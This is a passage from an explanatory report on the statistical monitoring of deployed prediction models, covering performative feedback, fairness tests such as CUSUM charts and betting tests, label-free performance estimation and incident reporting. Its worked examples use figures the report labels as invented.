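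The second model did worse than the first on patients with known outcomes. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between a prediction and what happened, was 0.407, against 0.116 for the first. Giving every patient a 50% chance would score 0.25. Agreeing with the specialists doesn't make a model accurate, because they may share the pessimism of the doctors who stopped treatment. Comparing models against the specialists' estimates can reveal that two apparently equal models treat the hidden cases very differently, but not which model is right.

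### Predictions that change what happens

Performativity can make a useful warning look wrong. Suppose a hospital flags 100 patients as likely to return within a month of discharge, and 60 of them would do so without help. Staff offer all 100 an early follow-up appointment, which halves the number who return to 30. In the records, 70 of the 100 warnings now look wrong, even though the appointments prevented 30 readmissions. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the model would learn that such patients are at fairly low risk, and staff might stop offering them the appointments.

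A prediction can also bring about the bad outcome it forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges a high-risk borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. A default then makes the prediction look correct in the monitoring data.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of how badly this can mislead. A cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and treats only those it predicts will do well, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it would help. The figures below are invented to fit the example.

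| Invented figures | Alive at six months when everyone gets radiotherapy | Alive at six months when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC improves because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

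A falling AUC is just as ambiguous. If a hospital that treated nobody starts treating high-risk patients, a fall means that the treatment is helping them. If a hospital that treated everybody stops treating low-risk patients, a fall means that those patients are doing worse without it. These results come from a simplified model with one yes-or-no feature, in which the earlier policy treated either everyone or no one.

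Checking calibration would have suggested a problem to the cancer centre, since the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30% did. But a well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after launch only if treatment did not change, or changed only for patients on whom treatment has no effect.

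They conclude that hospitals should monitor treatment decisions and patients' outcomes, not just accuracy. Comparing outcomes before and after launch takes few resources, but other things may have changed at the same time. They prefer a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen doctors or clinics get the predictions and the rest do not. The difference in outcomes between the two groups' patients then estimates the effect of using the model.

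Such trials are feasible outside medicine, and two have found results that an accuracy check would have missed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomised trial of data-driven student advising, which raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by seven percentage points. In the other trial, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

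### Detecting performativity with random predictions

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test to run before launch, while the deployer is still collecting training data. The deployer randomly assigns each case a high or low prediction, then compares the outcomes of the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference means that the prediction, or what people did in response to it, changed the outcome.

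If the outcome occurs at rate a in one group and rate b in the other, they estimate the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, as:

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

A bank would need about 336 borrowers in each group to detect a rise in loan defaults from 10% to 15%, and about 7,200 in each to detect a rise from 10% to 11%. With samples of these sizes, the test would still miss the rise about half the time, because the formula sets the expected result exactly at the significance threshold. The bank would need roughly twice as many borrowers to detect the rise four times out of five.

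Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion website that had randomly varied where recommended items appeared on the page. In the men's data, position had a tiny effect on clicks, and the test detected it in only 52% of runs with 100,000 observations. The test can also miss performativity if a prediction helps one group and harms another, because the two effects may cancel out.

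### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

A deployer that knows its model's predictions affect outcomes still has to choose what to monitor and which data to use. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) worked through these choices for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician discharges the patient either with a follow-up appointment within five days or without one.

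They compared three monitoring criteria. The first two use predictive values, which are the share of patients predicted to return who do and the share predicted not to return who don't.

| Criterion | What counts as a failure | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A predictive value falls too low across all patients | Easiest to interpret | Can miss a decline in one group |
| Subgroup | A predictive value falls too low in any listed group | Catches a decline confined to a listed group | Needs more data at the start, and can miss groups not on the list |
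| Over-confidence | Predicted risks are more extreme than the true risks for any kind of patient | Strictest, and needs no preparatory study | Less familiar, and may flag a model that was slightly off from the start |

Each of the three criteria could use either ordinary records, where clinicians choose the treatment, or randomised data, where chance partly decides who gets an appointment, which makes six procedures. With ordinary records, the first two criteria need a correction. If a certain kind of patient has a one in four chance of going without an appointment, each such patient who goes without one counts four times, to stand in for the three who got one. The hospital has to learn those chances by watching clinicians use the model for a while before monitoring can begin. If clinicians always follow the model, some patients have no chance of getting the other treatment, and the correction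 fails.

Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden rise in readmission risk after the 500th patient. Across 12 scenarios, they varied the size of the rise, whether it affected patients with or without an appointment, and whether it affected everyone, a listed group or a group that did not match the list. Each procedure used a control chart, a running total that triggers an alarm when it passes a limit, and had at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

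They also tested a seventh procedure, which ignored performativity and gave erratic results. It was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, partly because follow-up appointments had lowered its accuracy figure before anything went wrong. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

Of the six corrected procedures, the two that checked for over-confidence were consistently the best at detecting the change, especially when it was small or affected few patients. Neither of the other two criteria consistently outperformed the other. Randomised data sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those without one. More patients went without an appointment in ordinary practice, so ordinary records held more evidence about them. Randomisation made little difference to the over-confidence check.

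Feng and colleagues therefore favour the over-confidence check with ordinary records, which does not require a hospital to randomise care. But this approach assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the clinician's decision and the patient's outcome, which nobody can verify from the records alone. Their simulations did not cover cases where this assumption is false. All six procedures check only whether the predictions are right. Finding out whether using them helps patients would take a trial.

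### Whether choosing people at random is fair

A random investigation burdens someone who has given no cause for suspicion, mainly for other people's benefit. In the hypothetical audit, 392 of the 400 applicants had done nothing wrong, and none of them had much choice about taking part.

Even without an audit, however, the invented agency delays 2,720 blameless applicants a year because of their scores. Unless it audits, it also can't tell whether its heavier checks on group A are justified. A lottery gives every applicant the same chance of a check, unlike the scoring system.

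The agency could avoid much of the burden. It could pay the 400 on time and check their files afterwards, without home visits. It could tell them they were selected at random, compensate them for their time, and correct honest mistakes without a penalty. It should also correct any underpayments it finds. With these safeguards, the case for an audit of this size is strong. The panel of applicants that helps set the criteria would be suitable to approve it.

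Lending to randomly chosen applicants whom the bank would normally reject is harder to justify. The bank may lose money, and a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the bank had refused. The bank could limit random lending to small loans for people just below the cut-off, but it would then learn little about those far below it.

Withholding something at random is acceptable only when nobody knows whether it helps. A hospital that introduces a new score ward by ward can reasonably randomize the order, since patients on the later wards still get normal care. It can't withhold antibiotics from patients with suspected sepsis to find out whether the alert was right. A child protection agency could randomly select low-scoring families for additional visits, although these are intrusive too. It could not randomly ignore reports of danger.

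Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a model if its performative effects are subtle, experiments to detect them are too costly or unethical, and no other method can detect them. That standard is too strict if the worst plausible effect is minor, but it is more persuasive when a rare effect could cause a death or separate a family.

### Records that measure something else

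Even complete outcome data is misleading if it records the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case, a commercial system that US health providers used to choose patients for extra help. The system predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated high cost as a sign of serious illness. But Black patients had less access to care, so providers spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

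Monitoring how accurately the system predicted costs would not have revealed this, because the problem was using cost as the target. The researchers needed separate evidence of health, such as signs of uncontrolled illness. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced one measure of the bias by 86%. The new target is still a proxy for health, because a condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it.

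Some outcome labels are the organisation's own decisions. At the invented agency, "problem confirmed" means an investigator decided there was a problem. Liu and colleagues point out that past decisions in such organisations reflect policy, priority categories and the discretion of individual staff. The model's prediction can also influence the label. Feng and colleagues warn that a hospital may be more likely to readmit a patient whom its model has rated high-risk, which makes the rating look correct.

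To check such labels, the agency could give a sample of files to outside reviewers who can't see the score, the applicant's group or the original decision. If the reviewers overturned a quarter of the confirmed problems in group A, the number of people in that group whom the agency investigated needlessly would rise from 900 to 975. Successful appeals and reports from affected people are cheaper sources of evidence, but they cover only those who come forward.

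### Outcomes that arrive late

A borrower can default years after taking out a loan. Gower-Winter and Krempl left such delays out of their study, but they note that a deployer can either wait for every outcome or run the test on the outcomes it already has. Testing early can hide a harm if outcomes arrive faster for one group than for another.

Suppose that applications to the invented benefits agency arrive evenly over a 90-day quarter, and that every needless investigation takes exactly the average time, 60 days in group A and 40 elsewhere. If the agency counts cases on the last day of the quarter, it will have closed only a third of the needless investigations in group A, but more than half of those elsewhere. This difference would lower the apparent ratio between the two groups' rates from 1.98 to about 1.19, below the alarm threshold of 1.25, and so hide the disparity.

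The agency could instead group cases by application date and wait until nearly all have closed, but this would delay the alarm by months. A quicker option is to count any payment that is more than 30 days late, whether or not the investigation has finished. This count would include some applicants who turn out to have a real problem, so the agency would have to revise it later.

### Not knowing who belongs to which group

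To make these comparisons, the deployer must know who belongs to which group. Many organisations don't record ethnicity or disability, and existing records may be poor. Elmer and colleagues left race and ethnicity out of their study because the hospital's electronic records of both were unreliable.

Analysts sometimes impute ethnicity, or estimate it from other information. A common method combines how often people with a given surname belong to each ethnic group with the ethnic make-up of their neighbourhood, giving each person a probability of belonging to each group. These probabilities may be good enough to estimate a group's rate, but nobody should use them to decide an individual case.

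Errors in imputation usually make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose the invented agency imputes who belongs to group A, misses 2,000 of the group's 8,000 members, and wrongly includes 2,000 other people. If these errors are unrelated to who gets investigated, the ratio of needless investigations falls from 1.98 to about 1.63. With worse imputation, the ratio could fall below the alarm threshold.

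Imputation errors can also exaggerate a gap. If the scoring system penalises certain neighbourhoods, imputation based on addresses will place too many of the investigated people in group A. Disability is even harder to impute, because surnames and addresses reveal little about it and medical records leave out people without a diagnosis.

Asking people is more accurate, if they trust the organisation enough to answer. The agency could have an independent body survey a random sample of applicants, keep the answers away from caseworkers, and match them to the investigation records. Even a few hundred answers would show how often the imputation is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for people the agency investigates.

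## Testing the records over time

Even complete outcome data varies by chance. The invented benefits agency closes about 23 investigations of group A applicants a week and clears about 17 of them. If nothing changed, the number cleared would still fall between about 13 and 21 in most weeks. Anyone who reads these figures weekly needs a rule for telling a real change or disparity from chance variation.

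### Why a weekly 5% test goes wrong

A standard significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. An analyst who raises the alarm whenever this probability is below 5% has a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real gap, provided they fix the sample size in advance and test only once. An analyst who tests every week and stops at the first result below 5% adds to that risk with each test. Ramdas and Wang call this peeking in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), and point out that readers can rarely detect it from the data because analysts seldom report how often they looked.

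Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how quickly the risk grows. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces their results for a 5% test repeated after each new pair of cases:

| Number of looks | False-alarm risk, yes-or-no outcomes | False-alarm risk, normally distributed measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
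| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The risk is lower for yes-or-no outcomes because a significant result requires at least six pairs, so the first five looks cannot raise an alarm. The invented agency also records yes-or-no outcomes, but it adds dozens of cases between looks, and totals that large behave much like normal measurements. The right-hand column is therefore the better guide, and a year of weekly tests would produce a false alarm about a third of the time. With no limit on the number of looks, the risk reaches 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes.

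One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that an analyst who plans ten looks can keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% by using a threshold of 1.07% each time. This suits a clinical trial with a fixed end, but monitoring is open-ended, and staff will want to look again whenever something worries them.

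### Cumulative sum charts

Factories have long used the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, to detect small, lasting changes. The chart keeps a running total of how far each new result exceeds a target, after subtracting a small allowance for ordinary variation. If the total falls below zero, it restarts from zero:

New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's result − target − allowance)

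At the invented agency, about nine members of group A would face a needless investigation each week if the group had the same rate as everyone else. Suppose the agency takes nine as the target, with an allowance of two and a control limit of 12. Each week it adds the number of needless investigations in group A to a running total and subtracts 11, the target plus the allowance. An alarm sounds when the total reaches 12.

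| Invented figures | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless investigations in group A | 10 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Running total | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 13 (alarm) |

None of these weeks would fail a two-sided 5% test on its own, but together they set off the alarm. Group A's actual rate in the example, about 17 a week, would set off the alarm in two weeks.

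The chart's target is the rate for everyone else, not the system's own past average, so the chart can also detect a disparity that has existed since launch.

A lower control limit catches harm sooner but raises more false alarms. Analysts usually set the limit by simulation. In the trial of two chest X-ray products at NHS trusts, Luis and colleagues used records from a baseline period to estimate how likely each product was to report each finding, given the patient's age and sex. They then simulated 5,000 sequences in which nothing changed, and chose the limit that about 5% of them crossed. Three findings from one product and one from the other crossed their limits in the real data. The researchers caution that some of these signals may be due to chance, because they ran many charts without adjusting for how many they ran.

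Adjusting for patients' characteristics prevents an alarm when, for example, more elderly people arrive, but it can also hide harm. If the invented agency calculated each applicant's expected chance of investigation from past records that included membership of group A, the chart's expected rate would already include the heavier checks on that group.

A control limit that works at one site may fail at another. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used CUSUM charts to track the gap in error rates between patients with different insurance, in simulated records for 16 diseases. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on the simulated cohort than on the disease. Each chart's baseline came from only eight batches of 1,200 patients. The data were artificial, so the error rates don't carry over to real hospitals, but the result is a good reason to set the limit using local records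 rather than copy another site's.

### A chart for predictions that change outcomes

An ordinary CUSUM can mislead when staff act on the predictions, because treatment changes the outcomes of high-risk patients, and untreated patients mostly have low scores.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, adapt the chart to this problem. They use only patients who received standard care, and ask whether patients with the same predicted risk still have the same outcomes as before. The mix of untreated patients can then change without setting off an alarm. In its simplest form, the procedure works as follows:

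1. For each patient, take the difference between the outcome (1 if the bad event happened, 0 if not) and the risk that earlier patients' records would lead one to expect at that prediction.
2. Multiply the difference by the prediction, so that the chart can detect a change that affects mainly high-risk or mainly low-risk patients.
3. Add up these values from every possible starting date to the present, and keep the largest total, since nobody knows when a change began.
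4. Simulate outcomes for the same patients as if nothing had changed, and set the control limit so that false alarms stay within a planned total.

The method is valid under either of two assumptions. One is that, among patients with the same prediction, doctors' decisions to treat are unrelated to how the patients would have fared untreated. An analyst can relax this assumption by comparing patients who also match on other recorded factors. The other is that doctors select patients for reasons missing from the records, but the resulting bias stays constant. Either assumption can hold even if doctors treat more or fewer patients as their trust in the model changes, but the second could fail if doctors start to rely on different unrecorded signs.

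In simulations where the model deteriorated most for high-risk patients, the chart took longer to detect the deterioration when doctors trusted the model more, because fewer of those patients went untreated. An alternative chart that gave extra weight to rare untreated patients detected nothing when trust was high.

Feng and colleagues also applied their chart to real records of 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. They trained a model on patients who had surgery between January 2018 and May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. They used 200 patients to establish normal performance, began monitoring in mid-December 2019, and set the false-alarm risk at 20%. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. It could not show which change was responsible, but the researchers suggest several possibilities: the department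 had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health.

When they instead retrained the model continually and monitored it from October 2020, the calibration check raised no alarm. The model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still little better than chance, so it was not useful even though it passed the check.

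### Betting against the hypothesis of no harm

In a betting test, an imaginary gambler who suspects that a system treats two groups differently bets on each new result before seeing it. If the groups fare equally, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large profit is evidence of a difference.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, turn this idea into a sequential test of fairness. At the invented agency, each round would use one closed investigation from group A and one from elsewhere. Let *a* be 1 if staff cleared the group A applicant and 0 if they confirmed a problem, and let *b* record the same for the other applicant. The gambler starts with a pot of 1, and after each round:

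New pot = old pot × [1 + λ(*a* − *b*)]

Here λ (lambda) is the share of the pot at risk, which the gambler must choose before seeing the two cases. If λ is 0.2, the pot grows by 20% when staff clear only the group A applicant, shrinks by 20% when they clear only the other applicant, and otherwise stays the same. If staff clear both groups at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely, and the expected size of the pot stays at 1.

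Ville's inequality limits the risk of a false alarm. If there is no difference, the chance that the pot ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so for a 5% risk the alarm sounds when the pot reaches 20. This holds because a gambler who stopped at 20, and got there more than one time in 20, would leave with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The limit applies however often the analyst looks and however long monitoring continues.

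With 75% of group A's investigations ending in clearance and 65% elsewhere, a gambler who always risked 20% would reach 20 in 11 or 12 weeks on average. In practice nobody knows the best share to risk, so Chugg and colleagues use a rule that adjusts it after each round. If Δ is the true gap between the groups, they prove that the average number of rounds needed grows no faster than:

(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α))

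Halving the gap therefore makes the test take somewhat more than four times as long.

An agency that tolerates some difference can make the bet harder to win by subtracting the tolerated gap from *a* − *b* in every round, as Chugg and colleagues do. The same approach can test the invented agency's limit, a ratio of 1.25 in needless investigations per applicant. The agency pairs applicants instead of investigations, counts 1 for each needless investigation, and replaces *a* − *b* with *a* − 1.25*b*. At the invented rates, a gambler risking 20% would reach 20 after about 670 pairs on average. Group A submits that many applications in just over four weeks, but the agency must also wait for the investigations to close.

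Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with a standard test, repeated after every batch of cases, on credit, census and health insurance data. Without a correction for repeated looks, the standard test occasionally detected unfairness faster, but only where its false-alarm rate was above 50%. With a correction, it was usually slower than the betting test. When they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, the betting test kept its false-alarm rate within the limit, but the corrected standard test sometimes exceeded it.

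A test must be cautious to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) describes detectors that combine betting with the cumulative sum. One resets the bettor's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so losses during a quiet period can't delay a later alarm. This detector will eventually raise a false alarm, but the analyst can limit the chance of an early one. For example, if the alarm is set at a wealth of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 rounds is at most 10%.

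All these guarantees hold only if the cases are independent of one another. If one strict investigator handles 30 cases from group A in the same week, the results will cluster, and the risk of a false alarm will be higher than the formula gives.

### How small groups get missed

A monitor can control false alarms perfectly and still miss most real harms. The chance that a test detects a real gap of a given size is its power. For a single planned test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of investigations needed in the smaller group is approximately:

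n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)/k] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares cleared in the two groups, and k is the number of investigations elsewhere for each one in the smaller group. For group A, p₁ is 0.75, p₂ is 0.65 and k is 2.33, so the agency needs about 224 investigations, or ten weeks' worth. The betting test would take about 16 weeks to reach the same 80% chance, partly because pairing cases one to one leaves out more than half of the investigations elsewhere. But it lets the agency check the results every week without having to guess the size of the gap in advance.

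A group a tenth the size of group A, with the same disparity, would have 120 investigations a year. The agency would need about 155 to detect the disparity, which would take roughly 15 months. After one quarter, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more. The smallest groups, which are the easiest to overlook, would therefore wait longest for an alarm, even though the disparity harms each member just as much.

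The wait also depends on the choice of measure. For group A, a single planned test of needless investigations per applicant would need only about two weeks of applications to detect the difference, because that gap is larger relative to chance variation and the measure includes every applicant.

Roy and colleagues show how a report can conceal this problem. In their simulated records, error rates differed by about 11 percentage points between age groups, yet the test found no significant difference for any of the 16 diseases. Because the smallest age group had so few patients, the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. Of the 15 characteristics they tested, 12 had gaps smaller than the test could reliably detect. The largest gap was between combinations of race and insurance, which they had not planned to test because some combinations had so few people. An agency that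 reports "no significant difference" should therefore state the smallest gap its test could reliably detect.

Testing many small groups separately increases the risk of false alarms. If an agency runs 20 tests, each with a 5% false-alarm risk, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 64%. If the agency divides the 5% among the tests, each group's pot must reach 400 instead of 20 to trigger an alarm. Because the pot compounds, this takes only about twice as long, which is acceptable for a large group but not for one whose test already takes over a year.

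### Getting more from few cases

Organisations that use the same system can pool their evidence. If ten cities each had 120 investigations a year in the same small group, together they would reach 155 in under seven weeks. They should compare the groups within each city before combining the results, because a difference between cities could otherwise look like a difference between groups. Pooling can also hide a harm that occurs in only one city, so each city still needs its own chart.

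Privacy rules often prevent organisations from sharing individual records. In federated monitoring, each site analyses its own records and sends only totals or test results to a central team. The NHS trial used this method, and took an average of 20 seconds after receiving an image to show the result on a central dashboard. However, Luis and colleagues analysed the sites separately, so they did not test whether pooling would reveal harm to a small group. The platform also deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted the second trust's records. An agency that needs 15 months of cases to detect a disparity has to keep those records for at least that long.

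A longer window also collects more cases, but it reacts slowly. A gap of ten percentage points that opened three months ago would appear in a 24-month average as just over one point. The cumulative sum and the betting chart avoid most of this dilution because they can effectively start counting when the harm begins.

The agency can instead accept more false alarms. If it allowed a 20% risk of a false alarm for the small group, one planned test would need about 89 investigations instead of 155, or nine months instead of 15. This is often reasonable, because an alarm only starts a review, and reviewing 89 files is not very expensive. For the smallest groups, even this takes too long, and the agency will learn more from interviews or case reviews than from any test.

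Statistical models can also make performance estimates more accurate when few outcomes are known. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines several models' predictions on a small set of cases with known outcomes and a larger set without them. On hospital records, this reduced the error in estimates of performance within groups, compared with using the known outcomes alone, by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. These figures are averages over several groups and measures, so they do not guarantee better estimates for the smallest group.

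### Monitoring without outcome labels

Some outcomes take years to observe, and some are never observed. Many organisations therefore monitor signals they can measure without outcome labels, hoping these will change when the system starts to fail.

| Signal | Main assumption | Harm it could miss (invented examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | Harmful changes alter the data | Staff start taking longer over group A's cases |
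| The model's confidence | Confidence falls when accuracy does | The model confidently misreads a new type of payslip |
| Estimated error | Similar cases still have similar outcomes | A rule change makes previously valid claims invalid |

Monitoring incoming data works well for finding faults in that data. In the NHS trial, the platform flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and 90% of those had a real quality issue, such as poor positioning or an implant in the picture. But a change in the data is weak evidence of whether people are worse off. Cao took a model built to predict Californians' income from US census data and applied it elsewhere. The data from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1% in California to 14.9% in Washington, DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

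Other methods try to estimate the error rate directly. The simplest assumes that the model's accuracy equals its average confidence, so a model with an average confidence of 80% would be right 80% of the time. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes two refinements. One starts from the accuracy measured on older cases with known outcomes and adjusts it by the change in average confidence since then. The other uses those older cases to set a confidence cut-off and estimates accuracy as the share of new cases above it. In a test where the researchers gradually rotated two groups of artificial data points, both estimates failed to follow the decline in accuracy.

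Another approach gives more weight to older cases that resemble the new ones. If twice as many applicants are now self-employed, past self-employed applicants count about twice as much. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that such methods commonly assume the relation between people's data and their outcomes has not changed. This assumption fails if, for example, a new benefit rule changes which self-employed applicants are eligible.

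Koebler and colleagues relax this assumption for gradual change. Their method matches each batch of cases to the previous batch, in a chain that starts with cases whose outcomes are known. It requires only that similar cases in neighbouring batches have similar outcomes. The possible error grows with each match, so the method also estimates its uncertainty and triggers the collection of true outcomes when that uncertainty becomes too high.

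*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) looks at how much alternative versions of a model disagree on new cases, because more disagreement probably means they are less reliable on those cases. It proves that the method can detect deterioration, but only under certain assumptions about how the data change. A deployer can't fully check those assumptions without knowing the outcomes.

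The best of these methods are much better than the simplest, but still imprecise. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares how well they estimate sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are right. On one image-recognition task, estimates based on plain confidence were off by about 40 percentage points on average, and those from the best methods by 8.5. With an error of 8.5 points, someone monitoring a system might notice a collapse in performance, but couldn't tell whether staff clear 75% of one group's investigations and 65% of another's.

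These methods' largest limitation is that they estimate prediction errors, not harm. They can't detect harms such as a missed rent payment, an unannounced home visit or an applicant giving up. If the older outcomes came only from people the agency chose to investigate, the estimates also lack data on everyone else.

An agency can often do better by counting what it does to people, which also needs no outcome labels. The invented agency knows on the day it opens an investigation that it has selected 15% of group A and 8.75% of everyone else. It could detect that difference with about two weeks of applications. It can also count payments that are more than 30 days late. These figures measure real burdens without relying on any assumption about the model, though they don't show whether an investigation was justified.

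### Using a few true outcomes well

A small, steady supply of true outcomes makes monitoring much more reliable. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to predict the missing outcomes. They estimate the error rate on many cases from these predictions, measure how far the same method misstates the error rate on the few cases with known outcomes, and correct the overall estimate by that amount. The method's guaranteed limit on false alarms holds even if the second model is poor, although a better one gives earlier alarms.

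The first test gradually added noise to the pictures given to an image classifier. At each step, the monitor received one true outcome and 15 cases without one. The true error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760 and a monitor using only the true outcomes did so at about step 800, while a monitor with no true outcomes never did. In a second test, on a question-answering model, the error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the monitor using only true outcomes at about step 530. The combined method shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second, but most of the benefit came from having any true outcomes.

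The timing of checks matters when true outcomes are expensive to obtain. If an agency checks one case in every 100, a harm that begins just after a check will go unseen for the next 99 cases. Cao proves that no schedule based only on past outcomes can avoid this kind of delay in the worst case. The remedy is to use incoming data to decide when to check. If the data change sharply, the monitor requests the true outcome of every case for a while, but it raises the alarm only if those outcomes are bad. Regular checks continue in parallel to catch harm that leaves the data unchanged.

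However, harmless changes in the data can also trigger these checks. In Cao's experiments, such changes made the monitor request almost every outcome. The invented agency would then have to investigate thousands of people because, for example, a new form had changed how applicants describe their jobs, so it would need a cap on extra checks.

### Choosing a method

Deployers often have to make these choices without help from the supplier. Only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch, according to a review cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

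| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Outcomes arrive within weeks and groups are large | A betting test against the agreed limit, plus a cumulative sum chart for sudden changes |
| Outcomes take months or years | Charts of selection rates and late payments, with a random sample of true outcomes |
| Staff act on predictions and so change outcomes | A chart of patients or applicants with the same prediction who received the usual treatment |
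| The group is small | Pooled results from several sites, a higher permitted false-alarm risk, and case reviews |
| A single case could mean death or the separation of a family | A review of every known case, without waiting for a test |

The false-alarm risk should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and 5% is only a convention. In the invented example, for each week the agency fails to notice the disparity, about nine more people in group A face a needless investigation than would at everyone else's rate. If the agency raised the permitted risk from 5% to 20%, the gambler's pot would have to reach only 5 instead of 20, and the test against the 1.25 limit would take just over two weeks on average instead of just over four. That could spare about 17 people if the agency acted at once. But the agency would also have up to a one in five chance of someday opening an unnecessary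 review.

That trade-off seems reasonable for a review that takes an analyst a few days, but not if every alarm switched off a system that speeds up payment for thousands of other people, or if false alarms were so common that staff began to ignore them. The agency can use the same test for both decisions by opening a review when the pot reaches 5 and considering a pause only when it reaches 100. The panel of applicants that helps set the limit on harm should also help choose these numbers.

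## Collecting and combining reports from affected people

A statistical test of an agency's data can find only the harms that the agency records. Aggregated individual reporting can reveal other harms, such as missed rent or new debts, by collecting reports from the people who suffer them.

In the version Dai and colleagues propose, each scheme evaluates a single system, such as a model that several banks use to make loan decisions. Anyone the system affects may report an experience with it. An administrator collects the reports, combines them as they arrive, and acts if the combined reports meet a stated condition.

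| Part of the scheme | At the invented benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Evaluated system | The scoring model and the investigations it prompts |
| Affected population | Applicants and the people who live with them |
| Administrator | An independent body |
| Report | What happened, when, and what it led to |
| Aggregation | A running test of whether one group supplies too many of the reports, and a monthly reading of the comments |
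| Action | The agency opens a review within ten working days |

An ordinary complaints procedure does not combine reports. An agency could pay 90 applicants what it owed them, one at a time, without anyone noticing that all 90 belonged to the same group.

### Catalogues of AI incidents

Public catalogues of AI incidents also collect reports, but they cover any AI system rather than a single one. The AI Incident Database publishes incidents that outsiders submit, and the OECD's monitor gathers them from news headlines around the world. Most entries describe news events, such as one cited by Dai and colleagues about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. A researcher can count entries by type and severity, but can't use the count to calculate one system's rate of harm, because the entries concern different systems and don't cover everyone each system affected. Some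 harms, such as needless delays at a benefits agency, would probably never make the news.

The catalogues are more useful before a purchase, when a deployer wants to know what has gone wrong with similar systems elsewhere.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) define incidents to include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. There is reason to do the same when collecting reports about high-stakes decisions. If a caseworker at the invented agency cancels a mistaken investigation before it delays a payment, the applicant will never hear of it, so only staff can report the near miss.

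### Vaccine side effects and consumer complaints

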